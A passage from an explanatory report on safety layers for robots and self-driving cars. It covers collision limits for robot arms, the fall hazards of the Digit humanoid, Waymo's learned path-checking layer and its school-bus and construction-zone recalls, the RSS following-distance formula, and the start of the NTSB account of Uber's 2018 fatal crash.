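The range is very wide, and most of it comes from differences in how much information the safety system has about the person. A fixed zone treats someone leaning away from the arm the same as someone reaching into its path. The 6.8% figure is close to a worst case, though, because the tasks kept people beside the robot the whole time. In a factory where someone comes near once an hour, the same rule would reduce performance very little.

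On a real arm with people working around it, the arm completed 93.7% of the work with the new shield and 55.9% with the earlier one, close to the simulated results. In collision tests, the arm used four tool shapes to strike a force gauge that imitated five body parts, and it also struck a freely swinging pendulum. No measurement exceeded its limit. The arm followed a fixed routine when the shields were compared, so the percentages show how much the limits reduced the work completed, not how well a learned policy would adapt to them.

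Thumm and colleagues call their method certifiable, but their tests relied on a motion-capture system for the positions of people's bodies. If the shield is to replace a scanner and a fixed zone in a factory, both its sensors and the computer it runs on will have to reach the required performance level. The shield also checks a stop along the planned path, but a category 0 stop by the underlying hardware may leave that path, so the arm could briefly enter space that the shield has not checked.

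### What the arm is holding

A common objection to limits on speed and distance is that they don't depend on what the gripper is holding. At the same permitted speed, an arm carrying a knife is more dangerous than one carrying a sponge.

The numbers support the objection. Thumm and colleagues' energy limit for a trapped hand is 0.49 joules for a blunt tool and 0.02 for a sharp edge. They calculated that their arm, in one posture, would strike like a 4.26 kg weight. Such a weight could move at about 0.48 metres per second with the blunt tool, but only 0.1 with the edge. The ISO standard has a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed the weight carries 0.13 joules, which is acceptable for a blunt tool against a hand but more than six times the limit for an edge. (The limits for sharp tools are themselves uncertain, because they assume that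 human skin resists cutting about as well as the animal tissue used in the tests.)

This problem affects separation monitoring less, because the arm is at rest before anyone touches it. But a stationary blade can still cut someone who moves into it. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 metres per second has 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than the limit for a blunt tool. The 2024 shield's guarantee assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact.

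The standard takes the load into account mostly when engineers assess the installation. ISO (2025) defines a robot application as the arm, tool, workpieces and task program together, and contrasts a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues to show how risks differ. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition only implied that workpieces were covered. The 2025 edition still leaves out the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids, which need a separate assessment. During operation, Universal Robots' safety system can monitor the load's mass and centre of gravity, but those measurements cannot distinguish a knife from a spoon of the same weight.

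This works reasonably well for an arm that picks up the same part all day. An arm with a learned picking policy may handle thousands of different objects, including some that nobody expected. The installer can set the limits for the most dangerous plausible object, which slows the arm for all the others, or add a system that recognises objects and adjusts the limits. Thumm and colleagues' shield could use different limits for different tools, and it completed 92.5% of the work even with sharp ones. But the designers specified the tool's shape in advance, and a wrong label would lead to the wrong limit. Rules about particular objects and tasks need a further layer, especially for robots directed by language models.

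The load also affects whether stopping is safe. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep it trapped, and a gripper that loses power may drop what it holds. ISO's requirements therefore cover moving an arm without drive power, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 edition already required grippers to handle power loss and retain their loads. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping midway through an action can itself create risks. She recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to move at random points in testing and comparing its response with an approved plan.

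## The humanoid Digit: when stopping is itself a hazard

The Oregon company Agility, called Agility Robotics until March 2026, builds the humanoid robot Digit to move bins and parts in warehouses and factories. Digit's motors have to correct its balance constantly, even when it is standing still. An emergency button that simply cut the power would make Digit fall over, possibly onto someone, whereas an industrial arm would stay bolted to the floor.

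### Why a standing robot is not in a safe state

When a walking robot's motors lose power, its joints go limp and its legs fold. Brakes could lock the joints, as they do on an arm, but a robot caught in mid-step would then topple like a pole. The newest model, Digit 5, is about 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A uniform pole of that height and weight would release

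129 × 9.8 × 0.905 ≈ 1,140 joules

as it toppled, where 0.905 metres is half its height. Its top would hit the floor at about 7.3 metres per second. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take about 1.3 seconds. A real robot would bend and twist on the way down, but the energy would be of the same order, more than twice that of Spot running at 5.2 metres per second. The fall could hit anyone within about 1.8 metres, or further if the robot had its arms out.

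Digit therefore needs a safe state that it can hold without balancing, such as sitting. Sitting down takes time, working motors and a working balance controller, so the fallback is itself a manoeuvre that has to succeed, like the F-16's pull-up.

### Agility's protective layers

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* gives the company's own history of Digit's safety features. The third generation still had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Stopping when the signal is lost is sound practice for a robot arm, but it meant that a faulty connection could make Digit fall when it was otherwise working normally.

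Agility next added an onboard safety computer that could step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, whose triggers include lost communication. The motors stay powered until Digit can halt without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) gives the safety computer's rating as performance level d, the same as Universal Robots' safety functions.

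This arrangement resembles Simplex, but it is unclear from Agility's history which computer balances the robot during the stop. If the main computer does, a fault there could disable the fallback when it is needed, which would break Sha's condition that faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part. If the safety computer does, it needs its own balance controller. In either case, a powered stop may not help when a motor has failed or a foot has already slipped too far.

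Agility acknowledges that these additions could not guarantee the safety of people around Digit, so every robot it has deployed works behind physical barriers, in an area called a workcell. The barrier is the only layer that still protects people if the software, the motors and the safety computer all fail. However, workcells take up a lot of space and keep Digit away from any job that people are doing nearby. In *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If those figures are in feet, the cells would cover about 2,800 square metres.

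### How much of Digit's walking is learned

In 2024 Digit's walking still relied largely on a model of its mechanics. In *How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab*, Agility's chief technology officer, Velagapudi (2024), explains that in many cases a simplified model was used to choose where to put each foot, and a more detailed one to calculate the torques. Velagapudi says reinforcement learning helped with recovering from a stumble, for example, because the physics is particularly hard to model. Something may be pushing the robot, or its feet may be slipping, and it might not be able to tell which.

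The first policies that Agility trained in a new simulator walked well in simulation but slid around wildly on the real robot. Velagapudi's team spent six months working out why the simulated toes hit the ground differently from the real ones, rather than adding a penalty for slipping. He compares such additions to duct tape, because they pile up and make the policy behave unpredictably. With a better simulator, the team needed only a handful of rewards, for things like low energy use and symmetrical movement.

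Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a more recent controller, a single neural network that handles balance, steps and arm movements together. The network has fewer than a million parameters, and its training covered decades of simulated time in three or four days. Part of its reward depends on how close the hands are to target positions and angles, which the training software picks at random from everywhere the robot can reach. The network runs on the real robot without further training.

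Agility calls this network an "always on" safety layer. Training has made it good at staying upright, and it may well prevent many falls, but it has no hard constraint against falling. In the Unitree H1 experiment, even a filter that kept the joints within their limits did little to improve balance. It is unclear from Agility's accounts how much of the walking on customers' robots is learned. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news reported that the company still combines conventional control with learned policies when developing new skills.

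### Digit 5: avoid, stop or sit

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced the company's next model on 15 September 2026. *Cooperative safety* means that people and robots can share a space without handling the same object at the same time. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explained the term at a trade show in May 2025 and said that no humanoid had yet achieved it (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance from everything and stopping when someone comes too close. Wise pointed out that this rule works badly for a humanoid, whose job is to touch things.

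Digit 5 detects people with cameras and other sensors. It can then move out of the way, stop or sit down, and it gives visible and audible signals. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, says an independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection, while separate software assigns the work. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

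### One encounter in an aisle

Agility's announcements do not give the distances at which Digit 5 chooses each action, but an example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the robot is walking down an aisle at 1 metre per second, towards a person who is looking at a phone and approaching at 1.6 metres per second. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect the person and react, 0.8 seconds to slow steadily to a stop, and another 2 seconds to sit. It could instead step 2 metres into a side aisle, which also takes 2 seconds. As long as the robot is on its feet, the person has to be at least 2 metres away to be out of reach if it falls.

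| Action | Robot's advance | Person's advance | Distance needed, with the 2-metre margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and remain standing | 0.6 m | 1.6 m | 4.2 m |
| Step into the side aisle | 0.2 m | 3.5 m | 5.7 m |
| Stop, then sit | 0.6 m | 4.8 m | 7.4 m |

If the robot detects the person 8 metres away, it has time to sit, which is the safest choice. At 6 metres it does not have time to sit, so it should step aside if the side aisle is clear. At 5 metres it can only stop. The person is then 2.8 metres away and half a second later will be close enough for the robot to hit if it falls, unless its signals make them look up.

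If the person comes round a corner 3 metres away, they will be 0.8 metres from the robot when it comes to rest. None of the three actions keeps them out of reach. The robot can only keep balancing or lower itself as gently as it can without hitting them.

Even at half the speed, with the same braking, the robot needs 6.4 metres to stop and sit, because most of that distance comes from the person walking while the robot sits down. Each second saved in sitting shortens the distance by 1.6 metres. Seeing round the corner would also help. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors and on a handheld stop control.

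Sitting also reduces performance. If someone came within 7.4 metres once a minute and each interruption lasted ten seconds, the robot would lose a sixth of its working time. It may be carrying up to 22.7 kg, which it must not drop as it sits.

### A neural network inside the safety function

Simplex is meant to keep a robot safe whatever its neural network does, and the barrier around earlier Digits gave people the same kind of protection. Digit 5 relies on AI to recognise people, so if the AI misses someone, the safety controller will let the robot keep walking, even if the controller's own hardware and logic are perfect.

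The detector's error rate therefore becomes part of the safety case. If it missed a person completely in one encounter out of 100,000, and the robot met 20 people an hour, it would miss someone every 5,000 hours on average. To match performance level d's limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, it could miss only one encounter in 20 million. The comparison is rough, because these ratings deal mainly with equipment that breaks, and a network can miss someone while working as designed. Showing such a rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 60 million encounters without a miss.

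Checking many camera images in a row does not solve the problem, because a network that fails to recognise someone crouching behind a bin may fail in every image until the person stands up. A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. Two detectors that each miss one encounter in 10,000 would both miss only one in 100 million if their errors were independent. But if 1% of the first detector's misses had a cause, such as thick steam, that also made the second fail, both would miss about one in a million.

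Agility sets out two principles for AI in safety functions, and is contributing to a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The first is that developers should measure how well the AI performs, including how well they can detect its failures, and explain the remaining risk. The second is that they should monitor it after deployment, in case it performs worse than expected or meets conditions that nobody anticipated. Both are sensible, but the second is hard to meet because a robot cannot record a person it never detected. Someone has to compare its record with data from another sensor, recordings or workers' reports. Agility has not included a miss rate for Digit 5 in its announcements.

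The detection system runs on a computer from the chip company NVIDIA, as part of a package called Halos for Robotics. NVIDIA says the chip has a separate safety processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, so a crash in the main AI software should not affect it. This isolation, like that of Nesti and colleagues' split chip, does not correct a wrong measurement.

Halos also includes a reference design that uses fixed cameras around a worksite. When the cameras show that nobody is near, the design can suspend the robot's own safety functions, for example to let an automated forklift work at full speed inside a trailer. This recovers performance, but it makes people's safety depend on the cameras. One program checks for conditions in which the AI's output may be unreliable, such as a blocked camera or lighting unlike that in the training data. If it finds any, the system returns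 to a safe operating state and turns any suspended safety functions back on. NVIDIA does not say that Digit uses this design.

Agility's reported 65,000 hours of operation are only limited evidence for the new system. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours. Agility's deployed robots also worked behind barriers during those hours, so the total is better evidence of their reliability at work than of how well Digit 5 will protect a person in an aisle.

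### Brooks's objection to large walking robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, argues that full-size walking robots are dangerous to be near when they fall because they put so much energy into keeping their balance. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he advises people to stay at least 3 metres away and doubts that anyone will certify such robots to share a space with people until there is a safer way to build them.

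Brooks points out that the danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Its centre of mass also starts twice as high, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. Digit 5 is only slightly taller than an earlier version that weighed about 65 kg, but it is heavier, so its fall releases about twice the energy.

Agility's developers accept that their robots can fall. *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, a company-sponsored article from Stacker, quotes Hurst as saying that Digit is "balancing all the time" and reports that it has a lower centre of gravity and wider stability margins than a person. So far, Agility has kept people behind a barrier. It plans to have Digit 5 move away or sit before people come close. Hurst expects humanoids to take more than ten years to reach homes, which have children,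 pets and wet floors.

This answers much of the objection if falls are rare and the robot nearly always detects people in time. Suppose it falls once every 1,000 hours and somebody is within reach 5% of the time, so that a fall near a person happens once every 20,000 hours. If the robot is already seated in 99% of those cases, the interval rises to two million hours. But this assumes that falls are no more likely when people are near, which may be wrong because people can bump into the robot or leave things in its way. The robot may also have to sit down quickly, which could itself cause a fall. Outsiders can't judge whether Brooks's 3 metres is too cautious unless Agility publishes how often Digit falls and how often it sits down in time.

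Another option is to build the robot on a wide wheeled base, which lets it cut its power and stay upright, though it cannot climb stairs. Bloomberg's report describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled ones and a bigger risk to people nearby.

### Certification and ISO 25785-1

Digit has passed a field evaluation at one customer's site, carried out by a testing laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says such evaluations cover mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards and apply only to the site evaluated. The company also calls Digit "regulatory-approved", which overstates what an inspection of one installation can show. The evaluation is not evidence that Digit can work safely without a barrier.

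For Digit 5, an NVIDIA laboratory is inspecting the safety software, AI components and protection against cyberattacks. An outside certification body would then make the final decision. That outside decision matters because the laboratory, though accredited, is inspecting a product built on NVIDIA's own platform. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective. Agility plans early customer access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and a general release by the end of that year.

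No published ISO standard covers a robot like Digit. ISO's proposal for a new one says that ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability, whether they have legs, wheels or something else. Its title avoids the word "humanoid", which Wise considers vague, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

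The standard was a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which the responsible experts were still reviewing. National standards bodies normally vote on a later draft before publication, so the requirements can still change. Europe plans to adopt the standard. According to the entry from DIN, the German standards body, *prEN ISO 25785-1* excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids, much as ISO 10218 does for robot arms.

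Kevin Reese of Agility leads the project, and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics is also among the US delegation's leaders. Manufacturers know the most about how these machines fail, but they also have an interest in requirements their own products can meet. Shelton (2026), another Agility co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee in March that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

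ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. On 2 December 2026 China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the government would seek comments on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical.

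## Waymo's robotaxis: an independent check on every planned path

Digit 5's safety controller relies on a neural network to detect people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, goes further and uses AI in the layer that decides whether a planned movement is safe. A learned model plans each car's path, and this separate onboard layer checks every one. Waymo has explained what the layer is for but has published very little about how it works.

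### How the driver learns

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company blog post, describes the system as of December 2025. One part of a large model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) so that the car can react quickly. Another part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. A third part predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

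The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it. The company also trains the driver by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Another model, the *critic*, evaluates the driving on safety, obedience to traffic law and comfort. Waymo has not published the reward, so outsiders can't tell how heavily it penalises a collision compared with a slow trip.

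The critic also searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better versions of those moments, trains the driver on them and tests the result in simulation. Before a safety-relevant update reaches the cars, the company assesses it against twelve criteria, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*. This is conservative adaptation, as with Spot, but on a much larger scale. On the road, the car depends on the validation layer to keep it from following a bad path.

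### Two accounts of the checking layer

The December post says only that the layer is separate and rigorous, and that it verifies the paths the driver's model produces. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differs from its competitors'. A specialist could easily have taken the layer for a set of fixed rules.

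In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called the layer "AI-based". The layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not say whether it had changed the layer since December or was only describing it more fully.

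A learned check differs from Simplex, in which the guard is simple enough for engineers to verify. Its likely advantage is in handling rules that are hard to write as simple formulas. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a red light. A fixed rule against entering on red would block the correct path, and engineers would have to write an exception for the officer, then others for a broken signal or a fallen tree. A network that has learned from many such scenes might make fewer needless interventions. However, engineers can't verify a learned check by inspecting it, so they have to estimate how often it is wrong.

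Waymo's wording fits at least two designs. In one, learned models predict where other road users will be, and ordinary code then compares the planned path with fixed limits. Engineers could verify that comparison, but not the predictions it uses. In the other, a neural network evaluates the path directly, and the limits would be "hard" only in the sense that the driver cannot override the network.

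It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the large model that generates the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer uses these signals, one error could affect both the path and the check, much as a shared cause could make both detectors in the Digit example miss the same person.

Waymo has not published the layer's error rate, how often it intervenes, whether it has its own sensors or computer, or what the car does when the layer rejects a path. An older paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), describes some of the options. A second computer could bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. After a fault, the system compared the risks of carrying on, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Each of these can be unsafe, and pulling over did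 serious harm in a crash involving a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

### A check that anyone can inspect

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has published a rule that shows what a simple check on a path can look like. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop others from hitting it, so the rule aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The simplest covers following another car:

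gap ≥ vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car ahead. The rule assumes the car ahead brakes at up to B. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or more.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The car behind responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and brakes at 4. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8.

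- During the response, the car behind covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second.
- It then needs 16²/(2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop.
- The car ahead stops in 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.06 metres.
- The gap must therefore be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres.

This is the cart's braking rule, with the wall replaced by a car moving in the same direction. If the gap is 30 metres, a path that holds the speed at 15 metres per second passes the check. A path that speeds up to 18 while the car ahead stays at 15 fails, because the required gap would be 40.3 metres. When the gap becomes too small, the car must brake at b or more once ρ seconds have passed, as the formula assumes.

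Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to confirm the result for motion along a lane. In traffic, the car calculates a maximum acceleration for itself based on each nearby vehicle and stays within the lowest of these limits, which keeps the calculation manageable. The proof does not cover sensor errors, so a car that measures the gap wrongly can still crash.

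### Choosing the braking rates

There is no way to know from the car behind how hard the car ahead can brake, so someone has to choose a value for B. The table keeps the other figures from the example. It also shows how many 4.5-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour at exactly the required gap, and how fast the car behind could hit the car ahead if the car ahead braked at 8.

| Hardest braking assumed ahead | Required gap | Cars per hour | Impact speed if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² |
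|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 17.3 m | 2,480 | 8.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,120 | 6.1 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,790 | No impact |
| Instant stop | 39.8 m | 1,220 | No impact |

Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly is safest, but it treats every moving car as if it were parked and cuts traffic flow by about a third compared with assuming a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s². Other drivers also tend to cut into large gaps, and the car then has to drop back again. Assuming a maximum of 5 m/s² lets nearly 40% more cars through than assuming 8 m/s², but allows a crash at 30 km/h when the car ahead brakes hard.

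The car's own braking rate, b, is a similar choice. Raising b from 4 to 6 cuts the required gap from 25.7 to 15 metres, which is safe only if the tyres and road can deliver that braking. If a wet road halves both cars' original braking rates, the required gap rises from 25.7 to 43.6 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

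Webb and colleagues doubted in 2020 that people would agree on values for a wide range of traffic. They also objected that some rules of this kind focus on avoiding blame and do not fully cover how a car should respond to someone else's mistake. RSS does include a rule that a car must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. But the objection about values is serious, and may help explain why Waymo uses a learned check, which still involves such assumptions but makes them harder to see.

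### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
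| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. The human rates come from police reports and mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries based on an estimate that 32% go unreported. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, used the same basic method after 56.7 million miles. The crash data are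 public.

This is good evidence that the cars crash much less often than the average driver on those streets. Waymo acknowledges several limits. The comparison leaves out motorways, gives no separate result for deaths, and does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they set an easier standard than a careful, sober driver would. Some of Waymo's trips have nobody aboard to be hurt, though this cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments.

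The comparison cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. A Waymo car also differs from a human driver in its sensors, maps, attention and obedience to speed limits, and staff can give it information remotely when it meets something confusing. The results combine many software releases, and Waymo has not said which had the layer in its present form. Waymo could isolate the layer's effect by running the same driving software with and without it in simulation, or by publishing the paths that the layer rejected on the road and estimating how many would have ended in a crash.

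Waymo's system as a whole helps most at junctions, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. It had only 48% fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. This reduction is probably smaller because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, which is also why RSS makes the rear car responsible for keeping a gap.

### Passing stopped school buses

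These figures leave out cases where a car breaks an important rule without crashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out, then drove on while children might still have been crossing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The company had designed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After an August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

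Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. After the update, the software no longer ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped. Previously, the duty to wait for the bus had worked like a penalty that a strong enough reason to move could outweigh. It should have been a hard constraint.

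A check against traffic law should catch a plan to drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo published its first account of the validation layer on 9 December, the day before it filed the recall report, so the layer was probably on board during these incidents. The report does not mention the layer. Perhaps the layer had no rule for school buses, or it allowed the car to move for the same mistaken reason as the driver.

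The update may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the update had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, when the update was supposedly complete.

### Driving into closed lanes

On motorways, the cars also had trouble recognising where a rule applied. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

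The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo improved the cars' recognition of these zones, changed the priorities, and made the cars slow down whenever they might be in one. The cars returned to motorways on 25 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but within days another three cars drove into a closure marked with cones.

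From 11 November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's motorways. The order followed an incident in a construction zone and, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, another in which a Waymo car seemed to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Paoletto, who wrote *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), that the construction-zone incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it had restricted motorway driving elsewhere while it reviewed its performance.

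A path between two cones may be wrong because of what the cones mean, even if it breaks no physical limit, and a check that misreads the cones will approve it. The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Every car runs much the same software, so a scene that causes one car to fail is likely to cause the next to fail too, whereas ordinary drivers' mistakes are more independent of one another.

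Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because of the closed lanes and because some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Drivers sometimes have to ignore the posted rules and obey an officer, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A fixed check based only on traffic lights would get this wrong, which supports Waymo's choice of a more flexible layer, but the recall shows that the system as a whole still made the mistake.

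### One network or several parts

Other companies are moving towards *end-to-end* driving, in which a single network does nearly everything, from taking in raw sensor data to outputting steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them, and reports their claim that such systems can reason like humans. If they are right, a car could work out what to do in a scene that no engineer had planned for. More data and better models might also let newer companies catch up without repeating Waymo's 15 years of work.

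Waymo accepts part of this case. It used to have separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, and now prefers a few large models that learn from data which details matter. It also trains its main model end to end, so that errors in the final path can be used to correct every part of it. But the model still produces an explicit intermediate description of objects and the road, which the validation layer can check a path against.

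Srikanth Trirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot start again after a mistake. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems, but they could not meet its "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo has not published those tests. Axios notes that the company would benefit if regulators adopted standards that favour long experience.

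Runtime assurance does not depend on understanding the main controller, which weakens another objection in Waymo's blog post, that it is hard to see how an end-to-end network reaches a decision. The practical difficulty is that a guard gets very little warning from a network that outputs only steering commands. If the network outputs a path, as an end-to-end network can, the guard can check several seconds ahead. Waymo's own validation layer may be just as hard to explain if it is largely a neural network.

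The companies also disagree about sensors, which matters because an independent check that uses the same sensors as the driving system is subject to the same sensor errors. Tesla uses only cameras. Waymo found that its models perceived the surroundings much better with cameras, radar and lidar together.

### An end-to-end model beside a conventional stack

NVIDIA combines the two approaches in DRIVE AV, the driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. The company says an end-to-end model does the core driving while a conventional system runs in parallel. Ali Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, told Turing Post that the end-to-end model learns to drive from data and the conventional system provides redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails.

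The conventional side has its own safety-certified perception and planning, according to NVIDIA's product page, so it can do more than reject a path. If the learned model misses a stopped lorry, the conventional side may still detect it, and could in principle plan a way round it. This design is closer to Simplex than the one Waymo describes, and its explicit rules should be easier to verify.

However, a conventional planner may be too cautious in the unusual scenes for which NVIDIA wants the learned model, so the method for choosing between them matters a lot. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. NVIDIA's descriptions do not include the evaluator's rules or how often the conventional side takes over. The company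 offers the software both for cars with a supervising driver, who can correct a bad choice, and for fully driverless cars, which depend on the evaluator to choose correctly.

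## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: crashes in which protective layers failed

Waymo and NVIDIA have published little about what their cars' protective layers do in an emergency. Two crashes are much better documented because investigators obtained the cars' data. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Both cars had several layers of protection, and in both crashes a fixed rule that engineers had written to avoid one danger made another worse.

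### How Uber's car lost track of a pedestrian

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software, which was still in development. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over when necessary. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a main road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her:

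| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
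| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
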